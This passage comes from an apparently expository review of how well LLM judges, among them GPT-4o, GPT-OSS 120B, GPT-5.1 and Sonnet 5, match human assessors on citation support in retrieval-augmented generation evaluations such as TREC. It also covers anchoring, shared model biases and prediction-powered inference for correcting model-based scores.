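These kappas are very low, but a sample made only of disagreements will produce low values even for good judges. Suppose two judges each get 80% of yes-or-no items right, make their mistakes independently, and see equal numbers of good and bad answers. A third judge who never errs would have a kappa of 0.60 with each of them over the whole set. On the items where the first two differ, exactly one of them is right each time, so the perfect judge agrees with each of them half the time on average, and both kappas fall to zero. We can therefore tell from the values in the table which side the independent person favoured, but not how reliable either side is in general.

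The person sided with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors. If we count that person's labels as correct, and assume that GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o was right on about 78% of the from-scratch labels and the assessors on about 70%. Both assumptions are shaky. Nobody rechecked the labels on which the two sides agreed, and the recheck rests on one person, who chose full support for half of the disputed items. GPT-4o had labelled about half of the disputed items as partial support, and the assessors had most often chosen no support. A second independent person might have chosen different labels.

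Some of the assessors' mistakes are hard to dispute, though. One answer about Taylor Swift says that she and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gives both ages as 19 and calls the romance age-appropriate, but the assessor marked the answer as unsupported. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors often missed information in the middle or at the end of a passage. Occasionally they made the opposite mistake. One assessor marked a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported although the passage didn't back it up, perhaps because the assessor already knew the story.

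GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same, ignored unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and rated passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence. It could also be too strict. The researchers count GPT-4o as wrong for finding only partial support for a sentence that said Swift's relationship with the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner was controversial because of the age difference. That is debatable, because the quoted passage says the relationship was possibly illegal but not that it caused controversy.

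A second human rating helps correct a lapse, because another assessor probably won't overlook the same line about Joe Jonas. Rerunning a model that confuses a shared theme with support is less likely to help, because it will tend to make the same mistake each time.

### What happens when people see the model's label

On the 14 topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement between assessors and GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72%, and kappa rose from about 0.33 to 0.57. These were different topics, so easier material could explain part of the rise. There is little sign of this in GPT-4o's own labels, which had nearly the same average score on both sets (64% and 65%). The assessors' average moved towards GPT-4o's, from 53% to 56%.

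The change came largely from cases where the two labels were one step apart. Cases in which GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose none fell from 15.1% to about 8.5% of labels, while cases in which GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none hardly changed (5.9% and 6.3%). So assessors still rejected labels they thought were plainly wrong, but were more willing to accept a label one step from their own.

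A suggested label can raise agreement in two ways. It can prompt an assessor to look again and find a line they had missed, or it can act as an anchor, so that the assessor starts from the suggestion and moves away only for a strong reason. Only the first improves the labels. The recheck can't separate the two because it covered only disagreements, and a wrong label that an assessor accepted would count as agreement. Jones and colleagues' earlier experiments give some reason to worry about anchoring, since people who got no feedback did not learn to distrust an adviser that was always wrong.

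In the recheck, when assessors had overridden GPT-4o's label, the independent person agreed with the original label in 52% of cases and with the assessor's replacement in 37%. By that person's standard, overriding the model made labels worse more often than better.

A cleaner test would give the same items to two groups of raters, show the model's suggestions to only one group, and include some suggestions known to be wrong. Until someone runs such a test for a given task, it is safer to have raters commit to a label before they see the model's. Labels that raters chose after seeing a model's suggestions are also unsuitable for testing that model, because the raters may have accepted its mistakes.

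### Similar rankings can hide large errors

The TREC organisers repeated the comparison on 17 questions in 2025, using GPT-OSS 120B, a newer OpenAI model that anyone can download. Upadhyay and colleagues again found that the model and the assessors ranked systems similarly, and they call the model a reliable surrogate for scoring whole systems.

The scores themselves were much less similar. GPT-OSS 120B rated nearly every system higher than the assessors did, by about 13 points on average, and the difference varied widely. These are the weighted precision scores of five submissions:

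| Submission from | Assessors | GPT-OSS 120B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WING-II | 84% | 95% | 11 points |
| GenAIus | 78% | 82% | 4 points |
| UTokyo | 57% | 63% | 6 points |
| Johns Hopkins, multi-agent team | 49% | 80% | 31 points |
| Johns Hopkins, reranking team | 41% | 68% | 27 points |

The assessors put the UTokyo submission 16 points ahead of the reranking team's, while the model put it five points behind. GenAIus led the multi-agent team by 28 points according to the assessors and by two according to the model. Rank correlation can be high despite such disagreements because the systems ranged from below 10% to above 80%, and most pairs were too far apart for any sensible judge to misorder. But researchers testing whether a new version beats the old one are usually comparing two systems that are close together. The assessors may have been wrong here, as they often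 seem to have been in 2024, but nobody rechecked these labels.

A sister track at TREC shows that model judges can also differ from each other. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) evaluated reports that systems wrote from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. They needed 25,032 labels on whether a cited article supports a sentence, but human assessors produced only 17,071 because of an error in assigning the work. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini supplied the other 7,961. On a balanced sample of 1,000 human-labelled pairs, the model reached a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814. The organisers say this is similar to the agreement they found when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work themselves.

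To see how much the missing labels mattered, the organisers recalculated the scores as if every missing pair were unsupported, then as if every one were supported. The scores with GPT-5 Mini's labels were nearly the same as those that assumed no support. Lawrie and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 Mini was strict, although the missing pairs may have had little support. A separate judge based on Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, was far more lenient. It labelled 93% of one system's sentences as supported, compared with 64% under the mostly human labels. Kendall's tau between its ranking and the mostly human one was 0.663, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of about one in six pairs of systems.

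Even before these models, automatic judges agreed with human raters more closely on whole systems than on single answers. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared human attribution ratings with those of a smaller model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Across systems, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ratings, compared with 0.45 for exact matching against an answer key. For individual answers, the model's correlation was much lower and more variable. Even with a correlation of 0.96 across systems, the model could mislead when systems were similar. It put one system 4.3 points ahead of another (44.2% and 39.9%), but human raters put them only half a point apart (47.4% and 46.9%).

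Bohnet and colleagues also warn against scoring a system with a judge that is part of it. When they used the automatic judge to pick the best passage for each answer, the human score of their best system rose from 65.5% to 71.4%. But this selection also favoured passages that the judge overrated, so human scores were lower than the judge's scores predicted. The researchers therefore reported only human ratings for these versions. The same problem arises whenever developers train a model on a judge's verdicts and then publish that judge's score.

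### Newer judges do worse when they must find the evidence

GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. Niwa and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on 1,738 of their human-labelled claims. Each model judged whether a claim was supported, refuted or impossible to settle. The metric, macro-F1, averages a model's scores on the three labels, so a model can't do well just by choosing the most common one. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.31.

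| What the judge saw besides the claim | Four small open models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that human annotators had quoted | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the same page | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

When given the right passage, a small open model and a commercial one score almost the same. Larger models score higher when the judge has to choose among sources. A judge that did well in a test with short quotations, like GopherCite's, may therefore do much worse when it has to make that choice.

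The surrounding text can also mislead a judge. When the researchers added the original question and the full answer, the four open models labelled more claims "supported". One of them, LLM-jp-4, gave that label to 54% of claims without the extra text and 93% with it, although its instructions said to judge only the claim. It apparently treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it. GPT-5.1 lost about six points in the same test and Sonnet 5 about one. For weaker judges, at least, it seems better to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone and leave out the rest of the answer.

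The model with the highest overall accuracy may not be the most accurate on claims that directly answer the question, where errors matter most to the person who asked it. With a long extract as evidence, Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six models (74.6%), but only 67.0% on those claims. GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate overall (74.1%) but more accurate on those claims (70.7%).

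These results don't prove that people would do better under the same conditions. The human labels combine three annotators' searches, and one annotator who found evidence outweighed two who found none, so a single rater would also fall short of the combined labels. The 94% match in Niwa and colleagues' relabelling test, where annotators saw the quoted passages, suggests that people did much better than the models on that easier task, though accuracy and macro-F1 are different measures.

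Models do better when the comparison is with casual raters. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, GPT-4o judges with web search or detailed instructions did slightly better than human annotators, even when the annotators' ties were excluded. The case for replacing raters is therefore strongest when the alternative is a hurried crowd worker and the evidence is short. The strongest models of late 2026 could well justify replacement in more cases, but a research team still has to test its own judge on its own task to find out.

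### When models make the same mistakes

Checking one model against another is a risky substitute for human labels, as the TREC recheck shows. Thakur and colleagues also gave the 537 disputed items to Llama 3.1 405B, which agreed much more with GPT-4o (kappas of 0.60 and 0.46) than with the assessors (−0.20 and −0.06). Some of that agreement may be because both models were right. But both rated about half of the items as partially supported, while the independent person rated half as fully supported, so the models seem to share a bias toward the middle of the scale. A vote between them would preserve that bias and make it look like a consensus.

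Nahum and colleagues offer more favourable evidence. They took four existing datasets in which people had labelled whether a text is consistent with its source, and relabelled 160 items from each with a group of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Two of the researchers then judged the items where the models' labels differed from the original ones, without seeing either label. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident in a label that differed from the original, they were right over two thirds of the time.

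The two experts sided with the models in about 62% of disagreements on a set of dialogues, but in only 28% on a set of paraphrases. The design of the comparison favours the models. Because the experts looked only at disagreements, every correction they made turned a model's apparent mistake into a success, and any mistake that models and people shared stayed in the data as a correct label. The models deserved a score above 0.72, but the corrected score of 0.83 is probably too high.

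In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with itself across four differently worded prompts with a kappa of 0.71. Four different models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.52, and three crowd workers with a kappa of only 0.07. The crowd labels were clearly poor, but GPT-4's figure measures consistency, and the model could still give the same wrong label under every prompt.

### Letting a model decide what people check

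Nahum and colleagues' procedure suggests a way to use models without letting them decide the final label. One person rates each answer, a model labels the same answers, and a second person rates only those on which the two differ. In their four datasets, this would have required second ratings for 28% of the items, which corrected 13% of all labels. Rating everything twice would have required several times as many extra ratings. The second rater should not know either earlier label, so that neither influences the new rating.

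However, this corrects only the errors a model flags. If the raters and the model both treat a slogan as a fact, no one checks the answer again. Sending a small random sample of the undisputed answers to a second rater as well would give a rough estimate of how many such errors remain.

People and models can also divide the task. For part of its 2025 evaluation, TREC scored how complete an answer was by checking it against a list of essential facts, which models drafted and assessors edited. Upadhyay and colleagues compared fully manual scoring with several automated versions. The scores for essential facts matched the manual ones best when people had edited the list and a model only checked answers against it. They matched least well when models did everything, including writing the final list. Having people edit and a model check also saves labor, because each list is edited once per question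 but has to be checked against every system's answer.

Even then, the model scored answers higher than the assessors did. Using the same lists of essential facts, assessors found 39% of the facts in the best submission's answers, while the model found 48% and ranked a different submission first. Drafts from models can also create work. In a trial run of the RAGTIME track, models turned the passages that assessors had highlighted into about 146 questions per report. In the main evaluation, assessors wrote the questions themselves and settled on 16 per report.

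### Correcting a model's score with a few human ratings

If the goal is one percentage for a system, researchers don't have to choose between people and a model. They can let the model judge a large set of answers, have people rate a small random sample as well, and use the sample to correct the model's average. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

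estimate = model's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − model's pass rate on the rated sample)

Suppose the model passes 85% of 1,000 answers. On 100 other answers from the same system, it passes 84% and people pass 78%. The model's pass rate on that sample is six points too high, so the system's estimated pass rate is 85 + (78 − 84) = 79%.

Combining the model's ratings with people's makes the estimate more precise. With people's ratings alone, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or 4.1 points. The error in the combined estimate comes from the model's average on the large set and from the correction. The model's average has a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 = 0.00013. The correction is the average gap on the rated answers, where the gap is −1 if only the model passes an answer, +1 if only people do, and 0 if they agree. If they disagree on ten of the 100 answers, the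 split must be eight to two, and the variance of the average gap is (0.10 − 0.06²) / 100 = 0.00096. The two variances add up to 0.00109, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Matching that without the model would take about 157 ratings from people.

How much the model reduces the need for human ratings depends almost entirely on how often it and people disagree. Using a million model labels instead of 1,000 would raise the 157 only to about 178, because the correction would still be uncertain. If the model and people disagree on more than about 16 of the 100 answers, the simple formula gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the model.

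Researchers can avoid that outcome by giving the model less weight when it is less reliable. They start from people's pass rate and add only a fraction of the difference between the model's two averages:

estimate = people's pass rate + weight × (model's pass rate on the large set − model's pass rate on the rated sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The table shows what 100 human ratings are worth in the example, with the best weight for each case:

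| Disagreements in 100 answers | Simple formula | Best weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 248 ratings | 261 ratings (weight 0.85) |
| 10 | 157 ratings | 177 ratings (weight 0.71) |
| 20 | 82 ratings | 113 ratings (weight 0.37) |

GPT-4o's labels from TREC 2024 would have helped only a little. If partial support gets half credit and the labels are treated as independent, an unlimited supply of GPT-4o labels would have made 100 human labels as useful as about 122 with the simple formula and 141 with the best weight. A better judge would save more ratings, but that may not save much money. At $30 an hour and Rashkin and colleagues' final speed, each rating would cost 61 cents, so 57 fewer ratings would save about $35. At Niwa and colleagues' $7.50 per claim, they would save about $430.

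The method works only if the rated sample is random and comes from the same system as the large set, so each system needs its own human ratings. In the 2025 TREC data, subtracting GPT-OSS 120B's average overestimate of 13 points from its scores would leave the GenAIus submission at about 69% and the multi-agent team's at about 67%, but the assessors scored them at 78% and 49%.

The corrected figure estimates the share of answers that people would have passed if they had rated them all, so it also depends on the raters' standard. If raters accept the claim that Red Bull gives you wings, the correction will move the model's score towards that verdict.
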